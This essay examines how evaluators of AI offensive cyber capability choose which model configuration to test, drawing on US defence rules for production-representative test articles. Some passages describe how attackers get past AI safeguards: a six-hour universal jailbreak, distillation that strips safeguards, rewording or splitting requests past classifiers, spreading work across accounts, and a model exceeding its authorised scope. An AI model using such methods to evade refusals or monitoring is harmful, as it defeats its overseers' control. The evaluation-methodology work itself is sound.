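# Choosing a production-representative system to test in evaluations of AI offensive cyber capability

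## The parts of an AI cyber agent and the choice of what to test

An evaluation of offensive cyber capability measures how well an AI system can attack computers. Testers give the system a target, usually a practice network or software with known flaws, and record how far it gets. Governments and AI companies use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what protections it needs. Before an evaluation starts, testers must choose exactly what to test. Defence departments have long faced the same choice with weapons. Their rule is that operational testing calls for a *production-representative* article, meaning one that matches what troops will receive. AI testers have less guidance, partly because an AI product has many parts and its developer can change several of them without telling anyone.

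In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, ran Anthropic's newly announced model, Claude Mythos Preview, against an emulated corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts.

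The network takeover depended on more than the model, Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had explicitly directed the model to attack, given it network access, and allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Software also had to run the model's commands and return the output. If any one of these had been missing, the takeover would probably have failed. The *system under test* is everything whose performance a test should measure, and a *configuration* is one exact combination of its parts.

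### The layers

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text. This sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned, including how software works and how it fails. A model at this stage can continue text, but it does not reliably follow instructions, let alone work through an intrusion.

Later training adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions, reasons, uses tools and refuses some requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable harm, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a shift from training a model either to comply fully or to refuse, towards training it to help as much as the safety limits allow.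 A tester can therefore mistake a deliberately limited answer for a lack of skill.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It can contain much of the safety policy. When xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt, without changing the model's weights, the model refused far more harmful requests, according to xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025).

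*Classifier safeguards* are separate models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Technical report* on its gpt-oss-safeguard models describes their basic job, which is to check content against a written policy. OpenAI uses two tiers for GPT-5.5. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model assigns the response a threat type and blocks it if that type is high-risk. For GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model from September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes additional classifiers that monitor patterns inside the main model as it runs, and says the system pauses the output while another check establishes whether it is harmful.

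The next part is the *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and work over many steps. It is easy to confuse with the model. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which studies how agents handle flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), explains that *GPT-5.3-Codex* is a model and *Codex CLI* is a scaffold. The study combined models from four families with three scaffolds, giving 26 configurations for its detection task alone. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts the harness as part of the system being tested, because a restrictive harness can limit a capable model's score.

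Tools and network access determine what the agent can reach. In one set of expert-supervised tests, OpenAI gave Astra debuggers, disassemblers, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that work on parts of the job). The token budget determines how long the agent can keep going, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The same model can also be offered with more computing under a different product name. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that runs more computation in parallel.

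Account rules add a further layer of control. If an account looks risky, OpenAI may add monitoring, tighten the blocking or ban the user. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can turn on for accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use work (useful to attackers and defenders alike) that the standard one permits, so the same weights can refuse different requests depending on the account.

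### Who controls each layer

For a model that runs on its developer's servers, control divides roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who sets it | What an outside attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Developer | Nothing, short of stealing them |
| Later training, including refusals | Developer | Cannot retrain the model, but can look for wording that gets past the refusals |
| System prompt | Developer, and any company building on the model | Can often write their own, beneath whatever instructions the developer keeps in place |
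| Classifiers | Developer | Cannot switch them off, but can disguise a request or split it up |
| Scaffold | Developer, or the user | Can build or replace it freely when using the programming interface |
| Tools and network access | Whoever runs the scaffold | Can add almost anything on their own machines |
| Token budget | Developer sets prices and limits; user pays | Can buy more |
| Account rules | Developer | Can spread work over several accounts or take over a trusted one |

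With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the attacker controls nearly all of this and can train the refusals away.

An attacker may be able to bypass a safeguard on a hosted model even if they cannot change it. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single technique that works across many forbidden requests. It elicited prohibited content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a way to avoid the whole stack, in which an outsider trains another model on a strong model's outputs and the copy gains capabilities without the safeguards.

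The developer can change what its safeguards block at any time. Anthropic set the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 to block largely the same things as on Fable 5, with an exception for some vulnerability discovery. A test result for a deployed product therefore needs a date as well as a model name.

### The versions a tester can choose

A *base model* has had only pretraining. A *helpful-only model* has learned to follow instructions but does not refuse harmful requests. Developers use it to find out what a model could do if it did not refuse. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, for instance, the fully trained model refused the tasks, so Anthropic could measure skill only with the helpful-only version.

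A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model's weights. A *reduced-refusal checkpoint* refuses less than the launch version in a named domain, and is narrower than a helpful-only model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a reduced-refusal checkpoint for cyber work and a checkpoint representative of the launch model.

Testers can also use the *launch model with classifiers off*. It has the same weights customers get, with the refusals intact, but nothing outside the model blocks its answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a halfway setting, in which the safeguards run in observation-only mode.

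The *deployed product* is the model as ordinary users receive it, with every layer in place. A *trusted-access product* is the version vetted users receive, with fewer cyber restrictions. Because people use it, it also has some claim to be a fielded system. A developer's headline results can come from this version. The exploit-development results that OpenAI presented for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access tier for defenders, which the company states is not the default production configuration. A reader who misses that statement would wrongly attribute the results to the public product.

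### What "safeguards removed" can mean

Testers often say that a model's safeguards were removed, which can mean at least two different things. They may have switched off a classifier, which doesn't change the model, or trained away the model's refusals, which changes its weights and so produces a different model.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the choice of configuration can matter. The company measured how often three configurations complete requests for advanced attack work, such as exploit chains and authentication bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further, completed 95.0%. Someone who saw only the first two figures would conclude that removing safeguards makes almost no difference.

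That conclusion would be wrong even about the classifiers. OpenAI later reported that Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on a separate set of tasks that involved creating proof-of-concept exploits. Astra went from 2.4% to 92% on those tasks but, with the same access, fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests. The classifiers were probably blocking one kind of request and the refusals in the weights another. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which layer of safeguards was removed.

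Retraining also changes more than refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at certain specialised tasks as well as more willing to do them. OpenAI found that it beat Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark, but did worse on an evaluation of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber is therefore a poor stand-in for Sol without refusals. The 95% figure measures willingness to respond and doesn't establish that the attacks would work.

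Testers can also remove the prompt layer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a further-trained version of Astra for vetted customers, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, in a test without the deployment safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

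### The system and its environment

Most cyber tests take one of two forms. In a *capture-the-flag* task, testers hide a string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server, and the agent must exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Each task is small and tests a particular skill. No model had completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview later succeeded on 73% of them.

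A *cyber range*, such as AISI's 32-step corporate network, is an emulated network in which an attack can run from start to finish. The agent has to explore, break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and keep track of it all over many steps.

The range and everything else the agent acts upon make up the *test environment*. The logs, flag checkers and graders are measuring equipment, and neither they nor the environment are part of the system under test. This distinction helps identify where a result's limits come from. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off security alerts, so AISI cannot say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. This limit comes from the environment, because adding defenders would not change the model, its scaffold or its budget. The token cap is a limit of the configuration,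 which testers could lift by running the same range again with more compute.

OpenAI's browser test of Astra initially used an unrepresentative target, a fault in the test environment that OpenAI fixed without changing the agent. Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours, but experts then determined that the browser build lacked some of the production version's security protections. OpenAI asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours.

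The line between an agent's configuration and its environment is not always sharp. Permission to use a network is part of the configuration, while the machines on that network are part of the environment. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) discusses permissions as part of the environment, but allows that constraints inside the agent may enforce them. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that for agents the relevant unit is the "agent-in-environment". This view has some merit, since an agent's behaviour depends on its environment. But a developer ships the agent and not the victim's network, so it is better to keep the two separate when choosing a system to test.

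### One name, three test articles

Suppose a developer sells a model called Heron 3. Both the model and the details below are invented.

| | Research version | Public app | Vetted-defender service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Helpful-only checkpoint | Launch version | Launch version |
| Refusals | None | Standard | Standard |
| System prompt | Written by the testers | Developer's, with safety policy | Developer's, with rules for authorised work |
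| Classifiers | Off | Blocking | Recording only |
| Scaffold | Testers' own | Developer's coding agent | Developer's coding agent |
| Tools and network | Full attack toolkit, open route to the target | Code editor, restricted network | Security tools, approved targets only |
| Tokens per attempt | 100 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| Account | Tester's, no enforcement | Any paying user | Verified organisation |

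Testers run all three against the same range. The research version takes over the network in four attempts out of ten. A classifier stops the public app at the first request every time. The vetted-defender service gets halfway before running out of tokens. The claim "Heron 3 can take over a corporate network" is therefore true of the research version, false of the public app as tested, and unresolved for the vetted-defender service without a longer run. The testers also can't attribute the research version's success to its lack of refusals, because it had a different scaffold, more tools and fifty times the public app's budget.

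## What defence testers mean by a production-representative article

Tests of the three versions of Heron 3 gave three different results, and the testers did not have to decide beforehand which version mattered. US weapons programmes have less freedom because federal law specifies the decision that an operational test must inform, and Department of Defense policy specifies which version of the weapon the testers can use.

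### Fly before buying

Weapons usually go into production in two stages. The manufacturer first builds a small batch, known as low-rate initial production, then moves to full-rate production when the government starts buying in quantity. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the United States Code bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate production until it completes *initial operational test and evaluation*, the main test of whether the weapon works for the people who will use it. Congress first passed the rule in 1989.

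The official responsible is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the Director's office). *Production Representative Test Articles*, a DOT&E guidance page for people writing test plans, describes the goal as "fly before buying". The small first batch makes this practical because testers get real units from the production line before the government has spent most of the money. If they find a serious fault, only a few weapons need repair instead of a whole fleet.

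Under section 4171, the Director must approve the test plan in writing before testing starts. Afterwards, the Director must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that "the items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The finding therefore covers only what was tested. If the missiles in the test differ from those the factory will ship, someone has to argue that the finding also holds for the shipped missiles. Congress's defence committees receive the report in exactly the same form as the Secretary of Defense, and the department can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have it.

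The law also requires the Director to decide how many units to buy for testing in a major programme. During the test, the contractor's employees can do only the jobs that the department plans for them to do when the weapon is in combat use. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents doesn't count as an operational test.

Section 4171 never uses the phrase "production-representative", however. The department's own policy supplies that standard.

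### Developmental and operational testing

Most weapons go through years of testing before they reach the test that section 4171 requires. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, separates developmental from operational testing by who runs them and when. The two kinds of testing usually also use different articles and different operators.

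| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Components, prototypes, early configurations | Production units, or units that closely match them |
| Who runs it | Contractors and government | Government |
| Who operates the system | Often engineers and specialist testers | Trained military users |
| What testers want to know | Whether the design works and what needs fixing | Whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions |
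| Decision it serves | Initial production or deployment | Full-rate production or deployment |

A prototype is good enough for developmental testing. Engineers want to know early if a wing cracks, and a missing radio hardly affects that test. But a prototype can't show whether an ordinary squadron could fly the finished aircraft in combat and keep it working.

Developmental and operational testers often plan events together and share the data, partly to avoid doing the same work twice. Testers can also run an *operational assessment*, with realistic missions and trained units, on a system that isn't ready for production. The assessment can support an interim decision or an early fielding of limited capability, but for major weapons, software and business systems, it can't replace the initial operational test.

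### The 2010 criteria

In October 2010 J. Michael Gilmore, then the Director, wrote to the heads of the military's test organisations to explain how his office would judge whether a test article was good enough. His memo, DOT&E's *Use of Production-Representative Test Articles for Initial Operational Test and Evaluation (IOT&E)* (2010), is just over a page long.

Gilmore's first criterion covers how the manufacturer builds the article. Where possible, testers should use low-rate production units, built with the same parts, tools and manufacturing processes that the factory will use in full-rate production. A hand-built prototype can have the same design as the factory version and still fail differently, because some faults come from a cheaper connector or hurried soldering.

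The article must also run the intended production version of its software. Finished hardware running interim guidance code would not qualify. This is the criterion that applies most directly to AI products, which are almost entirely software.

The third criterion is that the logistics system and maintenance manuals for the fielded weapon should be in place. Operational testing measures suitability as well as effectiveness, and suitability includes whether ordinary crews can keep the weapon working. If the manufacturer's best engineer is on hand with spare parts during the test, the weapon will look more reliable than it is.

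For cases where low-rate production units are impractical, Gilmore set a fallback standard that relaxes the requirements for how the test article is made much more than those for what it contains. The article should at least contain the same parts and software as the low-rate units will. Its hardware and software should match the design that has passed three formal engineering checks (the critical design review, the functional configuration audit and the system verification review), with the appropriate major faults from developmental testing corrected. The manufacturing process should be as close as possible to the full-rate one.

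Finally, the programme must give DOT&E detailed information about any differences in process, so that the office can judge independently whether they are acceptable. It does this when it reviews the test plan, before there are any results. This makes it harder for a programme to blame a bad result on a difference it had never mentioned.

### Declared deviations in the guidebook

DOT&E's guidebook for writing test plans illustrated the standard with invented weapons. In one example, the programme will test 15 "production-representative" Gemini missiles. The manufacturer assembled them at the production facility, they have every capability the requirements call for, and the maintenance and support equipment is representative too. The one exception is the guidance module, where engineers used "white wires" (temporary wiring added by hand) to fix a problem found late in developmental testing.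 In the production missile, firmware circuitry will do the same job.

The declaration states in a few lines which part differs, why it differs and what will replace it. The tester can then work out which results the difference might affect. A hand-fitted wire could shake loose in flight where built-in circuitry would not, so the test might make the missile look worse than it is. The new circuitry could also have a fault of its own, which no test of the wired version would reveal. Either problem would mainly cast doubt on the guidance results, and the rocket motor results are probably still valid. If the programme had simply called the missiles "production-representative", nobody outside it would have known to ask about the difference. The guidebook warned that programmes should explain any exceptions, which would need DOT&E's approval.

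The other invented weapon is the Dakota helicopter, whose test plan matches each article to the event that will use it.

| Test article | Test event | Quantity | Start (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype aircraft | Developmental testing | 2 | 2007 |
| Spare parts for flight testing | All | As needed | 2007 |
| Prototype aircraft with survivability equipment | Limited user test | 2 | 2010 |
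| Components for live-fire testing | Live-fire testing | Set by a separate strategy | 2011 |
| Low-rate production aircraft | Initial operational test | 5 | 2012 |

The prototypes are used for years, including in a limited user test, a form of operational assessment, but only the five production aircraft are used in the test that supports the full-rate decision. The plan defines the configuration for that test as a whole helicopter company, with the five aircraft, pilots, maintenance staff and authorised equipment. An AI developer that tests several checkpoints before launch could use the same kind of table to show readers which version produced each result.

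Both examples come from version 3.0 of the guidebook. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) incorporated and cancelled the later version 3.1, so the examples are illustrations, not current guidance.

### A missile that wasn't representative

The Navy's Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) homes in on enemy air-defence radars. For its initial operational test, the Navy planned to use 11 missiles that it called production-representative and two from low-rate production. According to DOT&E's *AARGM* assessment for fiscal 2010, the office learned late that most of the 11 had hardware and firmware faults that the low-rate design no longer had. In all of them, the transmitter that reports on the missile's impact was liable to overheat and fail. Half had motor connections that were prone to break, which would leave the missile unable to steer.

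DOT&E objected that these missiles would not give enough confidence for a decision on full-rate production. The Navy agreed to change the mix to four low-rate missiles and eight of the older ones, and testing began in June 2010. Six of the 12 missiles soon failed in captive-carry flights, in which the missile stays attached to the aircraft. Four of the six failed on their first flight.

Four of the eight older missiles failed, as did two of the four low-rate ones, so the failure rate was the same in both groups. Twelve missiles are too few to settle whether the older ones were to blame, but DOT&E attributed the failures to a design prone to early failures and to insufficient developmental testing. The older missiles did make the results harder to use, because whenever one failed, the Navy had to work out whether the fault was in the weapon it was going to buy or in a version it had already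 replaced.

The Navy stopped the test in September 2010, after 12% of the planned flights. DOT&E withdrew its approval of the test plan and required the Navy to return with low-rate production missiles that included every correction. Gilmore issued his criteria the following month. His memorandum doesn't mention the missile, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The Navy spent most of the next year on repairs. DOT&E reported that the Navy had verified the corrections by January 2011, but then found nine more deficiencies in combined developmental and operational testing and restarted the operational test in August. DOT&E also judged that developmental testing should have caught four of the six original failures.

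The test included 185 flights and 12 live firings, all with low-rate production missiles. In fiscal 2012, DOT&E found AARGM operationally suitable, after software changes to improve its reliability, but not operationally effective, because its shortfalls largely negated its ability to carry out its main mission. Even with production missiles, parts of the test were unrealistic. For two of the firings, the Navy changed the threat scenario without DOT&E's consent to avoid a known weakness, and DOT&E counted both as failures.

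The Navy authorised full-rate production anyway, although it approved only the first lot. Section 4171 requires a completed test and a report, but a programme can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable. Because the Navy used better test articles, the test's findings applied to the missile it was buying.

### The current rule

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's current policy, requires operational testing to include an evaluation of the "production- or fielding-representative" system. "Fielding-representative" covers systems that nobody manufactures, such as software. Trained operators must use the system alongside any cyber defenders who will protect it. Conditions must be realistic and include the physical and cyber threats that the system is likely to face during its life, which the department now says include AI-based threats. A parallel rule requires lethality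 tests to use representative versions of offensive weapons.

For hardware, the instruction repeats most of Gilmore's criteria almost word for word. Its standard for manuals is slightly looser, because verified drafts are enough. It also calls for programmes to report any major manufacturing change that might affect performance, so that testers can decide whether their plans are still valid.

For software, the department defines a representative system as the hardware and software it intends to deploy, together with representative network operations and supporting cybersecurity. It also counts manuals, training, the helpdesk and upgrades as part of what defines the software. By the same approach, the test article for a commercial AI service would probably be the whole deployed product, including its classifiers and account monitoring.

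The instruction also lets testers reuse results from earlier events, but they need a formal process for deciding which results qualify. That process must include rechecking data they have already accepted, in case a later change to the hardware or software has affected it. For example, testers would have had to recheck the guidance results when the Gemini programme replaced its white wires. Follow-on tests cover changes made after fielding, and the department wants these tests to be "more dynamic" for software-intensive and AI-enabled systems.

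This text seems unchanged since December 2024. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no later change to the instruction as of June 2026, and DOT&E's *Legislation* page still included section 4171 in August.

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the office that enforces the standard, to drop any functions that the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts as a result, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track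 efforts were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026. GAO has asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

Test requirements may loosen further. GAO notes that a November 2025 memorandum from the Secretary directs the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2026 creates an alternative test pathway for new capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, identifies the provision as section 218 and describes it as open to some software and fast-moving programmes.

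These changes matter for the choice of test article because the standard relies on an independent tester's judgement. Even a programme's complete and honest declaration of differences is of little use if nobody at DOT&E has the time or knowledge to assess it.

### What the department asks of AI systems

The Department of Defense's separate manual for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), allows testers to examine an AI model as a standalone component but requires them to evaluate it as part of the complete system.

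For a drone that uses a model to recognise vehicles, testers would run a standalone test by giving the model labelled pictures and counting its mistakes. The manual calls for an independent set of test data that the developers never see, so that they can't tune the model to it. A model could score well on the pictures and still be useless on the drone. In an integrated test, the model runs on the drone's own computer, with the drone's camera and a human operator. Developers often compress a model to fit a small computer, which can make it less accurate, and the manual tells testers to consider this. Testers also have to find out whether the operator can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong.

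Under these rules, the programme manager must ensure that testers have the training data, the model's technical specifications and the trained models. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the model, including during the test. Without that information, the article could change partway through a test without testers knowing. Testers must also assess the effects of later model updates and of drift, a gradual change in performance.

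The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, though. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the department considers its procedures for that kind of AI the most mature. It plans to extend the manual when procedures for the other kinds mature. A cyber agent built on a language model falls outside the manual because it is generative AI, and often also because its developer used reinforcement learning to train it.

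The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had not closed this gap by summer 2026. As of July, its *DoW Issuances* page listed the AI manual with its original date and no changes. The page also listed a new manual on cyber developmental testing, from February 2026, and a companion list included a July 2026 instruction on testing cyberspace effects, but neither title mentions AI. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) does cover AI, but it concerns the earlier, developmental stage, and GAO points out that such guidance is generally not binding.

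If the department bought a cyber agent based on a language model today, Instruction 5000.98 would still call for a fielding-representative version in the operational test. But the AI manual has no procedure for deciding which version is representative when a developer can change the model's refusals, classifiers and scaffold separately.

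## Whether the AI model stands for the product, the weapon or the threat

The defence rule applies to the system that the department is buying, while many AI cyber evaluations assess what a hostile user could do with a model. Even a complete procedure for choosing the fielding-representative version of a cyber agent would not solve this larger problem.

A defence test also includes an enemy, but a separate standard applies to it. When the Navy tests a ship against anti-ship missiles, the ship is the system under test and has to match the ships the fleet will receive. The incoming missile is part of the test environment and has to match what an enemy would fire. The two are easy to tell apart because they are different objects from different countries.

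In a cyber evaluation, the AI model is the system under test, but it often also stands in for an attacker's tool. Testers who use the production version with its safeguards on may learn little about an attacker who has removed them, while those who copy the attacker's setup learn little about the product. Militaries also want to use the same technology. Opening remarks at a U.S. Senate hearing covered both the AI-enabled offensive tools the department could field and the enemy AI it has to counter.

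### Three roles

| Role of the model | Typical decision | Whose configuration to test | More dangerous mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Whether to release it, and with which safeguards | The developer's, as customers will receive it | Overrating the safeguards |
| Weapon | Whether a commander can rely on it | The military operators' | Overrating its ability |
| Threat | How much protection to put in place | The attacker's | Underrating its ability |

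The last column shows that the cautious choice depends on what the model represents. Giving the agent extra tokens and a better scaffold is cautious if the model represents a threat, but reckless if it represents a weapon, because the commander will expect a success rate that the operators can't reproduce.

### The argument for several test articles

The case for testing more than one version of a model has three premises:

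1. A test informs a decision.
2. A decision concerns a situation, meaning particular people using the system for a particular purpose.
3. The configuration tested should match that situation.

If all three hold, and a model faces decisions about several situations, it needs several test articles.

The Department of Defense builds the first premise into its planning. Under Instruction 5000.98, each test strategy includes a "decision support key", which sets out the data each decision will need. Some AI testing is not designed to inform a decision. A university team may run a model through a benchmark just to see how fast capabilities are growing, and a regulator may use the result a year later. The regulator can still apply the premise by checking whether the team's configuration resembles the one the regulator has to decide about.

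The second premise is too simple for a public release, which exposes the model to ordinary customers, people hunting for jailbreaks and vetted defenders all at once. This strengthens the argument, because even a single decision can then require several test articles. Someone also has to list the situations beforehand, and they may miss one.

The third premise is too strong. Suppose testers train away the refusals of Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, and give it their best scaffold and a huge token budget. If it still can't get past the first machine, the public app almost certainly can't either, so testers have little reason to test the app's attack ability separately. A mismatched test system is good enough when testers know whether the mismatch raises or lowers the result. They don't always know, as GPT-5.6-Cyber's mixed results compared with the ordinary model show.

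The tested configuration should either match the situation it represents or differ from it in ways whose effect testers can explain. Testers therefore need a separate configuration only where situations differ in something that could change the result, and they can often use the same one to inform two decisions.

### When testers can afford only one

Range tests take money and expert time, so a tester may be able to test only one configuration. An obvious choice is the most dangerous one, because if it is harmless, the others probably are too. This reasoning is a large part of the case for removing safeguards, and it makes sense for a first test.

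Testing the strongest configuration settles the question only when the result is low. A high result, such as Claude Mythos Preview's takeover of AISI's network, leaves open whether a product's safeguards would have stopped the attack, which is what someone deciding on a release needs to know. For a commander, the worst case is instead a tool that stops halfway through an operation or damages a hospital's network. Testing the strongest configuration could hide the first problem and might never reveal the second.

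The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual that supplements the instruction, directs testers to represent adversaries' "most likely and most dangerous" validated courses of action. Validation ties the dangerous case to what a real adversary could do. For example, a worst-case test might reasonably assume a hundred million tokens and a team of experts if the adversary is a state, but not if it is a teenager with a stolen credit card.

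The department also allows an alternative to *full-up system-level testing*, which tests the complete, combat-ready system against live threats or targets. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but the programme must estimate the cost of both the full test and the alternative. The alternative must combine tests of parts and whole systems, accredited simulations and, where appropriate, combat data. DOT&E decides whether the alternative is adequate, and the Secretary informs Congress.

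AI testers could borrow this approach by running one permissive configuration through the whole range, then feeding the recorded requests and outputs to the product's classifiers to see where they would have intervened. This takes much less work than a second full run, but it would probably overstate how well the classifiers work, since a real attacker would reword a blocked request and try again.

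### What belongs in the test article

Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how well its weapons work against real targets. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a system configured for combat must include "all hardware, materials, and software that may influence the ..."

A good rule for AI testers is to decide what they are measuring, then include every part of the configuration that could change the result. If they measure how often Heron 3's public app takes over a network, they need to include its refusals, classifiers, scaffold, tools and token budget. They also need account monitoring, because a ban on the second day would end the attack. If they only measure whether the app will write a piece of malware in a single answer, monitoring matters much less, because the app would already have written the malware before the ban.

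The word "may" means testers don't have to prove that a part matters before including it, so anyone who leaves one out should have a reason to think it doesn't matter.

The definition doesn't specify which version of each part to use. The public app and a criminal's setup both have a scaffold, for example, and only the model's role determines which one belongs in the test. When the model stands for a threat, it is also a mistake to include safeguards that the attacker wouldn't face. Someone running stolen weights on their own servers has no account with the developer, so a test of that threat shouldn't include account bans.

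### How defence testers validate a stand-in for the enemy

Testers often can't get the enemy's actual weapon, so they use a *surrogate*, such as a target drone that flies like a particular cruise missile. A U.S. Navy instruction describes three steps, each the responsibility of a different organisation. The developer verifies the surrogate by checking that it matches its design. A part of the department then validates it by comparing it with the real threat. Finally, the operational test agency accredits it, formally deciding that it is good enough for the intended use.

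DOT&E's *Threat Representation* makes each military service responsible for comparing the surrogate with the threat. The comparison should cover both technical and operational attributes and finish well before the test. DOT&E then approves the surrogate through the test plan. The evidence for the comparison comes from intelligence. DOT&E's threat office, where Defense Intelligence Agency analysts work with engineers and modellers, helps testers obtain and study foreign equipment. According to DOT&E, the office's validation reports describe how a surrogate differs from the intelligence data and how those differences could affect the adequacy of the test.

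Under the guidance, testers of space systems should use the actual threat if possible, otherwise an accredited surrogate, and failing that an accredited simulation. The last resort is a "white card", an artificial prompt that tells operators to respond as if an attack had happened.

In cyber tests, people usually play the enemy. Military red teams act as the opposing force in exercises, where they emulate and, if possible, replicate a specific attacker's capability and methods, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024). These teams can be less capable than the attackers they represent. MeriTalk, covering an earlier DOT&E report, described a gap between the red teams and advanced attackers. A network that withstands a weaker red team may therefore still be vulnerable to the actual attacker.

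### What would validate an attacker configuration

Suppose testers want Heron 3 to stand for a ransomware gang. A validation report could look like this, with every detail invented.

| Attribute | What investigators know about the gang | Test configuration | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Paid accounts, replaced after each ban | Helpful-only checkpoint | Too high |
| Scaffold | Free public software, lightly modified | Testers' own, tuned for months | Too high |
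| Tokens per victim | About 20 million | 100 million | Too high |
| Human help | Two experienced hackers who step in when the agent gets stuck | None | Too low |

Because of the last row, the testers can't be sure that their result is an upper limit on what the gang could do, as they could from the other rows alone. Two good hackers might make more difference than 80 million tokens, and the testers can only find out by running some attempts with human help. Testers who describe a configuration as "conservative" without writing out the comparison can easily miss this kind of difference.

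Evidence for the second column could come from the developer's records of banned accounts, from firms that investigate break-ins, or from servers that police have seized. No such evidence exists for a new model, because nobody has attacked anything with it yet. Defence planners have a similar problem with future weapons, and the Department of Defense's lethality manual advises them to consider categories or families of threats when they lack details on specific ones. AI testers could likewise validate a configuration for "criminal groups using paid accounts" rather than for one gang.

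If investigators know what the gang achieved with last year's model, testers could also run that model in their configuration and see whether it achieves roughly the same results. A large gap would show that something is wrong with the surrogate. A close match would be encouraging, though the gang might use the new model quite differently.

Whoever does this work should consider the Navy's division of labour, which is missing when a single developer builds the attacker configuration, declares it realistic and accepts the results.

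### Weights stolen by a state

A state that steals a model's weights controls as much of the configuration as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and can afford far more computing power than most such users.

Here the model clearly stands for the threat, and testers could plausibly test either of two systems. They can take the launch weights and remove the refusals themselves, which is closest to what the state would do. Or they can use the developer's helpful-only checkpoint, which saves them the retraining but may differ from the launch model in other ways. Either choice is defensible if the testers declare the differences.

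Even with every safeguard removed, a test lasting a few weeks probably gives only a minimum for what a state could achieve with the model. A state could spend a year training the model further and pair it with professional hackers and secret exploits.

This test helps the developer decide how heavily to guard the weights. The developer faces that decision as soon as the weights exist, which may be months before release, and faces it even if the release is cancelled. Results from the public app have almost no bearing on it.

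### A government's own hacking tool

If a military wants to attack with an AI agent, the agent is a weapon and the production rule applies in its original sense. In lethality testing, the weapon's users or host platform must fire the production-representative version at a target typical of those it is meant to defeat. For offensive cyber tools, Department of Defense testing covers the effect on both the enemy system and the mission it supports. If an agent gains control of an air-defence server but the radars keep working, the test has not shown that the agent can disrupt the mission. Testers also evaluate collateral damage where appropriate.

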